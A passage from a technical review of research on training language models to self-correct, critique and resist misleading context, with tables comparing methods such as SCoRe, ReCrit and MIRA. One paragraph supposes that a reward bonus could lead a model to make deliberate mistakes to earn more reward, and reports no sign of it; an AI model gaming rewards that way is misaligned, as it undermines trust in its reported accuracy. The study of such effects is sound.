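The obvious way to train a model to correct its answers is to fine-tune it on examples of good corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had the model answer each mathematics problem, told it that there might be an error, and had it answer again. They fine-tuned one version with a method called STaR, using the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They fine-tuned another with Pair-SFT, using wrong answers that they had paired with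 separate right answers to the same problems.

Kumar and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all 500 test problems. The table converts these figures into a fix rate, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected, and a break rate, the share of right first answers that it made wrong.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
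| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, with right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

STaR trained the model only on examples in which a wrong answer was corrected, and the model then changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right made the STaR and Pair-SFT models change their answers less often. With these examples, the Pair-SFT model never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

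Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the model trains on the original model's mistakes but makes different ones after fine-tuning. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The other is what they call behavior collapse, where the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with little or no change.

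Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but doesn't prevent the collapse. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by answering correctly the first time and keeping that answer as by learning to correct itself. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only second answers, both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't earn more by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

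bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. The two changes therefore carry equal weight, unlike in the reward that made Xi and colleagues' critic too aggressive.

When α is above 1, the total reward over both attempts is higher for a corrected mistake (1 + α) than for two right answers (2), so a model might in principle learn to make mistakes on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

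SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Before training, a second attempt cost 11.2 points, and afterward it added 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. (There were also fewer wrong answers left to fix.)

First answers also improved, from 52.6% to 60.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8%. So practice in self-correction had no visible advantage over ordinary training for the model's first attempt. Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python problems and tested it on another. Its first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while its second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

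The coding experiment also shows that, for a model, repairing another model's programs is a different skill from repairing its own. Pair-SFT scored 59.8% at repairing faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but its score on its own programs fell from 56.1% to 54.3% on the second attempt.

### Rewarding the change between two answers

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Double-Checker, trained models to respond to criticism from a user. The model answers a science question, then answers again after reading a comment that may challenge the first answer, ask the model to check it, or express approval. The comment never gives away the solution, and its tone is random, so the model can't learn to change its answer whenever the user sounds doubtful.

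The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

A model rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward for correcting a mistake as for being right all along, and the same reward for giving up a correct answer under pressure as for failing a question it couldn't solve. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with such a reward, the model corrected more wrong answers but also abandoned more correct ones, and the two increases were about the same size. Its accuracy after criticism hardly changed (45.4% before training and 45.0% after).

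With the full method, average accuracy on three science tests, measured after criticism, rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Share of all questions, average of three tests (%) | 4B, before | 4B, ReCrit | 9B, before | 9B, ReCrit without finalizer | 9B, ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 39.2 | 37.9 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
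| Right after criticism | 38.2 | 51.5 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 55.6 |
| Wrong answer made right | 0.3 | 19.1 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 13.5 |
| Right answer made wrong | 1.4 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Before training, the smaller model rarely changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one, so its main problem was that it revised too little. Training raised its fix rate from under 1% to about 31%, and its break rate from about 4% to 15%. This is a large net gain, but the model did not become more resistant to unfounded criticism, which was one of the aims.

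The larger model's results suggest that some of the breaks come from ReCrit's last step, a "finalizer". This is a separately trained model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Without it, the trained model broke fewer right answers than before training and fixed almost three times as many wrong ones, so it had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The finalizer added more fixes but nearly tripled the breaks. This breakdown covers only the larger model, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller model's 13-point gain came from the finalizer.

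Xu and colleagues treat first-answer accuracy and the response to criticism as separate abilities because a model can improve at one and get worse at the other. On the chemistry test, ordinary reinforcement learning gave the 4-billion-parameter model a better first score than ReCrit did (56.0% vs. 50.5%), but after criticism that score fell to 54.5%, while ReCrit's rose to 61.0%. They aimed the training mainly at the response to criticism, so ReCrit's lower first score doesn't mean it failed at its goal. But ReCrit provides no evidence that training in self-correction improves first answers. It also doesn't show transfer to new subjects, because the training questions came from the same sciences as the tests.

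### Why first answers may not improve

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives a mathematical reason for this. If *a* is the share of right first answers, the revision formula can be rearranged as

final accuracy = *f* + *a*(1 − *f* − *b*)

where *f* is the fix rate and *b* the break rate. One more right first answer adds only 1 − *f* − *b* right final answers, because the model might have fixed the mistake anyway or might go on to break the right answer. For the smaller ReCrit model, that value was about 0.96 before training and 0.55 after. As a model gets better at revising, a reward for the final answer puts less pressure on it to be right the first time. In the video experiments, such a reward turned the effect of reflection from negative to positive while first-answer accuracy stayed flat.

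The gain from revision, *f* − *a*(*f* + *b*), also shrinks as first answers improve, so researchers who choose among training methods by this gain will tend to favor models with worse first answers.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar split for a model that generates images and then edits them to match a request. Reinforcement learning raised the share of edits that repaired an image from 11% to 38% and halved the damage to already correct images, from 20% to 10%. The gain came mainly from these repairs, not from better initial images.

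The researchers also tested how well the model's internal activations separated correct images from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was between 0.80 and 0.82 before this training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The model seems to have learned to make better use of the information about correctness it already had. If the same is true of text, training in self-correction could raise accuracy a lot without making the model better at judging answers.

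### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Models can also learn about mistakes during pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each solution calculates a chain of quantities, and a typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. For the "retry" data, the program generating the solutions inserted these mistakes, each followed immediately by a marker that cancels it and then a valid step.

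The comparison models trained on the same total number of tokens, but their solutions contained no errors. The retry models therefore saw fewer problems, yet they did better. Training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training to 94% with the highest error rate, a 50% chance that each step started with a mistake.

Models trained with a 20% error rate canceled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, which suggests that training on mistakes did not teach them to make many. Their accuracy on the 23-operation problems was 10 to 14 points above that of models trained without errors. Even so few cancellations could account for the whole gain, since fixing one problem in seven would be enough. The models may also have got better at choosing valid steps, because each canceled step in the training data is a labeled example of an invalid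 one.

Ye and colleagues found that detecting mistakes was much easier to learn than correcting them. A simple classifier applied to the activations of a model trained on error-free data identified whether a step was valid with 99% accuracy, but it caught only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. Using the classifier to reject steps and sample new ones raised accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two percentage points.

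Adding the skill after pretraining was also hard. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on retry data, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, although it took about as much training as the original pretraining. Critique fine-tuning, by contrast, changed models noticeably in about 100 updates. But those models had already been trained on a large part of the web, which includes some people noticing and correcting errors, whereas the pretraining data for Ye and colleagues' models contained no mistakes.

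The experiment used one artificial kind of mathematics, so its tests measure only the narrowest generalization, to harder problems of the same kind. It is still valuable because the researchers controlled exactly what the model saw in training, which nobody can do with a commercial model.

### Priming models to check and backtrack

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%, a difference they set out to explain.

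Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (gave up on an approach and tried another) more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning was building on these habits. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed the same habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then ran the same reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen.

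Two controls make this more convincing. When Llama trained on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, it ended at around 30% to 35%, so length alone didn't help. When it trained on solutions with the right habits but wrong final answers, it did as well as with correct solutions, so it couldn't have improved just by copying right answers. Similarly, in critique fine-tuning, the students improved even though many of the critiques contained errors.

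Gandhi and colleagues then tried training data less specific to the game. They selected mathematical web pages that contained examples of these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this version again performed about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten mathematical text with few such habits, improved much less.

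This is good evidence that such habits can cause later gains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. Every set of examples included backtracking, either alone or combined with checking, setting subgoals or working backward from the target, so none had checking without backtracking. The web pages mixed all four habits. Countdown also suits this style of work unusually well, because the model can easily check whether it has hit the target and mostly needs to keep trying. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another.

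The final tests also used Countdown. The results with the web pages therefore show that a habit learned from general mathematics can help with a particular game, but not that practising the game helps with anything else.

### Rewarding only the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) tests that more directly. Its models attempted a task and, if an automatic check found a failure, wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, training rewarded only the tokens in the reflection, not those in the answer. The experiments used Countdown and function calling, where a model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its settings.

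First attempts improved anyway, before the model had written any reflection.

| First attempts right (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling, average of four models | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| Countdown, average of six models | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. But a reflection on a failed Countdown puzzle can include a working equation, in which case the training would reward the model for solving the puzzle in its reflection. They print one example in which the trained model's reflection is shorter and more general than the untrained model's, which counts against this explanation but can't rule it out. They also didn't train comparison models by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether rewarding reflections worked better than rewarding answers.

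Bensal and colleagues also tested all ten trained models on unrelated tasks, and the results are evidence against a general improvement in reasoning. The average change was −0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, −0.6 and −0.3 on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and +0.1 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained 10 points on Countdown, lost about two on each mathematics test. The paper fairly presents these results as reassurance that the models forgot little, but they also show no transfer, even from Countdown's arithmetic puzzles to the grade-school arithmetic in GSM8K.

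Results from second attempts also need careful interpretation, because a model that knows it has failed can often succeed just by trying again. *VRL-Bench* (2026) let agents retry failed tasks without showing them their reflections, and in one setting success still rose from 36% to 50%. Seeing reflections can add to this gain. On a set of simulated household tasks, agents that usually saw their reflections averaged 7.1 points more than agents that never did, although the 95% interval ran from 0.9 to 13.3.

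Other methods train the first attempt more directly. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model also reflects and retries, but it then learns to produce its successful second attempts straight from the original question. This should improve first attempts whether or not the model has become more critical. *R³L* (2026) combines reflect-and-retry training with supervised practice on verified corrections, because models trained with comparable methods that lacked this practice became worse at reflecting during training.

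### Does reflection change answers?

Reasoning models often keep rechecking after they reach an answer, but this visible doubt may not be the reason for their accuracy. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used a language model to find each point where a solution reached a candidate answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

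More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes models that keep reflecting after they have reached the right answer.

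The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds. If 80% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker would confirm 80% of them. The models also reflected more on easy problems, where there was less to correct. For a strong model, rechecking takes a lot of compute but has some benefit. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, increasing errors by about a quarter. A version that allowed extra reflection on selected problems still lost 2.9 points.

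Their training experiments are more relevant to what causes the gains. They took long, correct solutions and cut each one off after its first candidate answer, then after its second, and so on up to its sixth. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection but the same number of tokens. Across two student models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the set with the most reflection than on the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the reflection that followed them for only 0.3.

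Another experiment varied how many of the training solutions contained a real correction, from none to all of them. This made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.9% with no corrections and 26.6% when every solution had one, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.1% both times. The trained models also got no better at changing a wrong answer to a right one. Reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern. It improved the first answers of two other models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

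So models can learn to solve problems better from text full of rechecking, even when the rechecking never catches a mistake. Kang and colleagues suggest this happens because reflective solutions show several ways of working on the same problem. That would also explain why, in the one-problem experiments with critique fine-tuning, critiques of varied attempts worked better than critiques of one model's attempts. If so, critique training might improve reasoning by showing the model more ways to approach each problem, rather than by teaching it to find faults.

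These counts can miss some self-checking, because a model can also doubt itself before it reaches any answer. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates reflection on intermediate steps from reflection after the final answer. Kang and colleagues' method would count the earlier checking as part of the first try, so some of the improvement in first answers could still come from checking. However, their student models used about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer whichever set they were trained on, so there is no sign that the more accurate ones did much more of this early checking.

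The apparent conflict with the Countdown experiments is probably due to the difference between the tasks. In Countdown, a wrong result is obvious, and a model that keeps trying will often succeed. In competition mathematics, a wrong answer usually looks as plausible as a right one, and a model that rechecks its work tends to repeat the reasoning that led to the error. Visible doubt can therefore be an important cause of success when answers are easy to check, but contribute little when checking is hard.

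The results for the models that Chen and colleagues trained to judge answers are consistent with this. The largest was as accurate as its counterpart trained to solve problems but wrote about a quarter as many tokens, so its accuracy is unlikely to come from more rechecking at test time. If learning to judge helped, it probably improved the model's first attempt. Kang and colleagues' method of splitting solutions at the first candidate answer would test this.

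## Comparisons of how far reasoning training transfers in general

Several critique experiments raised scores in subjects that the training hadn't covered, but ordinary training can also produce large gains of this kind, so critique training has to produce larger ones to show an advantage. When Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base only to solve mathematics problems, its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. The original study of critique fine-tuning (CFT) reported a gain of about eight points on GPQA but gave no score for ordinary training. The starting models differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but practice at solving problems could plausibly account for all eight points.

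### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues began with a survey of more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained to reason. They gave each one four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning. To measure transfer, they averaged the relative gains within each group of tests and divided by the gain in mathematics:

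relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index above zero means some of the improvement carried over. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whatever their size or architecture.

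Released models differ in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained their own on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, based on whether its answers were right. They trained two others with SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, one with that model's long reasoning included and one without it.

| Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy (%) | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
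|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning (4) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| IFEval alone | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

(In the second row, Huan and colleagues print 45.2 and 60.0 for the last two versions, but the individual scores average 44.1 and 51.0.)

The averages in the second row overstate how much SFT helped. On one planning test, all three trained versions rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69%, which suggests the untrained model was mostly failing to answer in the expected form. Without that test, the averages are 36.6% before training, 37.5% and 35.7% for the two SFT versions, and 46.2% after reinforcement learning.

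The planning test also distorts the index, because dividing by such a low starting score makes the relative gain enormous. Applying the printed formula to the individual scores gives an index of about 86 for SFT with long reasoning and 84 for reinforcement learning, but the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6. SFT on short solutions gets 741.5, mainly because its mathematics gain was so small. The raw scores are a better guide, and they clearly favor reinforcement learning.

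SFT also changed the model's writing much more than reinforcement learning did. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", many of them several times. The model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 such tokens. So a habit of second-guessing can spread to other tasks without improving them.

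### Gains that stop at certain subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported less favorable results for reinforcement learning. It compared 18 released models trained this way with their starting models on 16 tests. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points on the kinds of task each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points on the others. The second average is negative because three models each lost more than 23 points, but 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their training domain. Eight got worse even inside it, so some of these changes may reflect the test settings or how the developers trained their models.

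Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code, and one on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost 1.8 on everything else combined, improving at code and getting worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse in its own domain.

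They conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. But when they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points outside mathematics.

Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Nearly any good training could draw out unused abilities in a base model such as Qwen3-14B-Base, whereas the DeepSeek model already reasoned at length. The gain that a critique study has to beat therefore depends heavily on the starting model, so it needs to be measured on the same model the study uses.

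### On-policy data as an explanation

In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. This refinement is useful because reinforcement learning and SFT usually differ both in the signal and in whether the model itself wrote the text it trains on.

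In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how SFT and reinforcement learning affect forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model already had. (This is a different group from the one that trained models to judge their own solutions.) They trained instruction-tuned models on one task and measured the average loss on others. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points from SFT on a larger model's solutions but lost 36.4 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points and lost none on other tasks. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most settings, and using a simpler algorithm also made little difference.

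SFT could avoid most of the forgetting if the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of every epoch (pass through the data), but a single batch written before training wasn't enough. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer the explanation that forgetting grows with how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task, and that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between this shift and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

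On-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics data. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but many of their other scores rose for one model and fell for the other.

Their explanation is that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes the picking. Let *M* be the strategies that work on a new question and *S* the ones that training on similar questions favored. In a simplified linear model, they prove that after training

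chance of picking a strategy that works = π₀(*S* and *M*) / π₀(*S*)

where π₀ is the probability the original model gave to those strategies. Suppose it picked strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and training favored A and B. If only A works on the new question, the chance of picking a working strategy doubles from 20% to 40%. If only C works, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

Checking one's work can also be a strategy. On this account, critique training should help on tasks where checking is useful and hurt on tasks where it replaces a better strategy.

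SFT is riskier in the same model because it favors only the strategies in the teacher's solutions, so the match between teacher and student matters. Cheng and colleagues found that after SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse in every area outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B-Base scored higher on GPQA Diamond than it did after reinforcement learning.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence from a task close to critique. It trained models to produce counterexamples, which a program checked. Accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K was 83% before training, 82% after SFT and 88% after reinforcement learning. This fits the on-policy account, but the paper didn't compare against a model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so we can't tell whether the gain came from searching for counterexamples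 in particular.

### Performance that dips and then recovers

The case against SFT depends partly on how long training runs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, their results resembled those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics, limited gains in code and science, and worse instruction-following. When they continued training to eight epochs, many of the scores outside mathematics fell early, then recovered and finished higher than they started.

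| Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy (%) | Before training | Mathematics, short solutions | Mathematics, long reasoning | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 |

More updates alone didn't explain the recovery. After 640 updates, the GPQA Diamond score was 59.9% with eight passes through about 2,560 examples, but only 46.8% with one pass through all 20,480. Responses were longest around the time performance was worst, so their length gave some indication of the stage of training.

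InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, improved at science but did not recover on IFEval, where it started at 51.1% and finished at 46.9%. Weaker models tended to imitate the length of the training solutions without gaining the benefit. Training on poor solutions lowered scores broadly, and a high constant learning rate over 16 epochs eventually lowered even mathematics scores. Long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

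Gandhi and colleagues had tested their Countdown models only on Countdown. Here, training on long solutions to the game raised Qwen3-14B-Base's GPQA Diamond score by nine points, though Qwen3-8B-Base gained only two. Ren and colleagues suspect that habits such as backtracking and checking carried over. That is plausible, but the long solutions also contained much more working of every kind, and the study didn't test solutions with only the checking removed. Bensal and colleagues, by contrast, had found no transfer from Countdown.

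### Learning rates and forgetting

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 points on average. How much a model forgets also depends on the size of the updates. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate can prevent much of this loss while keeping comparable performance on the target subject. None of the methods they tried, including their own, entirely removed the trade-off between general and target performance.

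Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, use the same point to challenge the on-policy explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by about one point but preserved 9.3 points on older abilities. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the case in which Chen, Razin and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

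Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that it held back learning. It may have worked for Joshi and colleagues because they used smaller batches, which allow more updates per epoch. On-policy training still had an advantage on American bar-exam questions, where an on-policy method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On-policy training seems to be an easier way to avoid forgetting, but not the only way.

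However, a small learning rate isn't always best for transfer. Ren and colleagues found that after one epoch, transfer from long mathematics solutions was even weaker at a smaller rate. A model that has barely changed will keep its old abilities but acquire few new ones.

### What this means for critique experiments

The original CFT run made about 100 updates in a single pass, not many more than the 80 in Ren and colleagues' first epoch. If critiques produce a similar dip, a study that stops that early could miss transfer that appears later. Conversely, if the comparison model stops in the middle of its own dip, critique training will look better than it is. Nobody has shown that short critiques cause the same dip as long solutions, so this possibility justifies reporting scores throughout training but not dismissing the existing results.

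The choice of teacher can also make critique training look more or less effective than it is. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on text the student writes. Students improved at mathematics after training only on code or science questions, and switching to a teacher of a different origin affected the results more than switching subjects. A science gain after training on mathematics critiques could therefore come from the teacher. When CFT with GPT-4o's critiques does no better than SFT on a Llama model, the cause could be a poor match between teacher and student.

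Models that earn rewards for their own verdicts don't have this problem, which may be why judging practice has transferred fairly well. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, rewarding the model's judgments improved its problem solving, while training it to imitate explanations did not. The on-policy account predicts that result even if critique has no special value. But it can't explain why CFT beat SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, because GPT-4o wrote both the critiques and the solutions. It also can't explain the leads over solving-only training in *JudgeRLVR* and *Critique-Coder*, because the solving-only models also learned from their own outputs.

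Learning rates can also produce false results if critiques and solutions train best at different rates. Each method needs to be tuned separately, using scores on other subjects as well as the target subject. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings for SFT on chemistry questions by the chemistry score alone, they gained 2.2 points in chemistry but lost 7.1 more points on other abilities than with settings chosen for both.

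The surveys of released models can't show whether critique helps. They group models by training method and subject but don't record how much of the training involved finding faults, and developers who add critiques usually change other things as well. The surveys also count correct answers, so they might not reveal that a model had started to reject sound information. A more direct test would train the same model separately on critiques and on solutions, each written either by the model itself or by a teacher. It would tune the learning rate separately for each run and score the model at every epoch. If critiques beat solutions only when the model writes them, then it matters who writes them. If critiques also win when the teacher writes them, the benefit is more likely to come from critique itself.

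## Experiments that train models on misleading context

In these experiments, researchers plant an error in the model's input, ask an ordinary question, and reward the model if its final answer is right. Unlike in critique training, they don't tell the model to look for faults. A model that relies on the error will usually miss the reward, so doubt is rewarded only when it leads to a better answer.

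A model trained on misleading context can be tested on misleading inputs to see whether it learned to resist them, and on clean inputs to see whether its reasoning improved more generally. It also needs to be tested on inputs with true added context, to see whether it has become too suspicious.

### False descriptions in the model's own words

*MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that answer questions about images. It started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 18,000 visual reasoning and mathematics problems, and made the misleading inputs in four steps.

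1. The untrained model describes the parts of the image that matter for the question.
2. GPT-5.4, which has the image, the question and the right answer, adds plausible errors to the description and records each change. It might misread a chart by one or two units or swap two nearby points in a diagram. Its instructions forbid it to change anything the question states, or any detail that doesn't affect the answer.
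3. Another model tries to answer from the description alone, without the image. Yin and colleagues keep the altered description only if this model answers correctly from the original version and incorrectly from the altered one.
4. The altered description goes at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had just written it.

The last step imitates a common failure in which a model misreads an image and then reasons correctly from the misreading. The training update skips the planted text, so the model learns how to continue from a false description but not how to write one. Yin and colleagues also kept all the original problems, so about a third of the training inputs were misleading.

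The model attempts each problem eight times. On misleading inputs, four attempts continue with a reflection trigger, a sentence such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." The other four continue directly from the description. GRPO can then favor attempts that recheck the image and succeed over attempts that follow the false description and fail.

The reward is

reward = 0.4 × format + 1.0 × accuracy + 0.2 × correction × format × accuracy

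The format and accuracy rewards are each 0 or 1. The correction reward is the share of planted errors that the model explicitly rejects and corrects, according to a judge model. It is zero for original problems and counts only when the final answer is right.

### How much the planted errors added

MIRA averaged 52.9% on seven clean benchmarks, 5.0 points above the untrained model's 47.8%. Scores on the four mathematics tests rose by an average of 7.0 points. The gains were smaller on tests further from the training data, at 2.5 points on MMMU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 4.1 on HallusionBench, which uses images edited to contradict common sense. On FREAK, a harder test of the same sort, the score rose from 30.0% to 30.6%, although the paper reports a gain of 0.4 points.

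Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6 |
| Planted errors, no triggers | 55.1 |
| Planted errors, triggers on every attempt | 55.8 |
| Planted errors, triggers on half of the attempts | 56.7 |
| The same, plus the correction reward (MIRA) | 57.2 |

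MIRA therefore beat ordinary training by about 1.6 points, or a little over a fifth of its total gain. It also beat ordinary training in other Qwen models.

| Average on four mathematics tests (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6 | 70.0 |

Across the four models, MIRA scored higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost one. This consistency makes a small real benefit likely, even though a difference of one or two points on a single model could easily be noise. However, the evidence is limited to Qwen models, since all four belong to that family.

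Part of the lead may come from extra training. MIRA's data added misleading versions to the original problems, so two passes through it included roughly 50% more inputs than two passes through the originals. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues held the number of inputs at 14,000 and varied the share with planted errors. The average score was 54.7% with none, 55.3% with 30%, 55.8% with half and 54.9% with 70%. The best mixture beat training without planted errors by only about one point, and they chose it after seeing the results.

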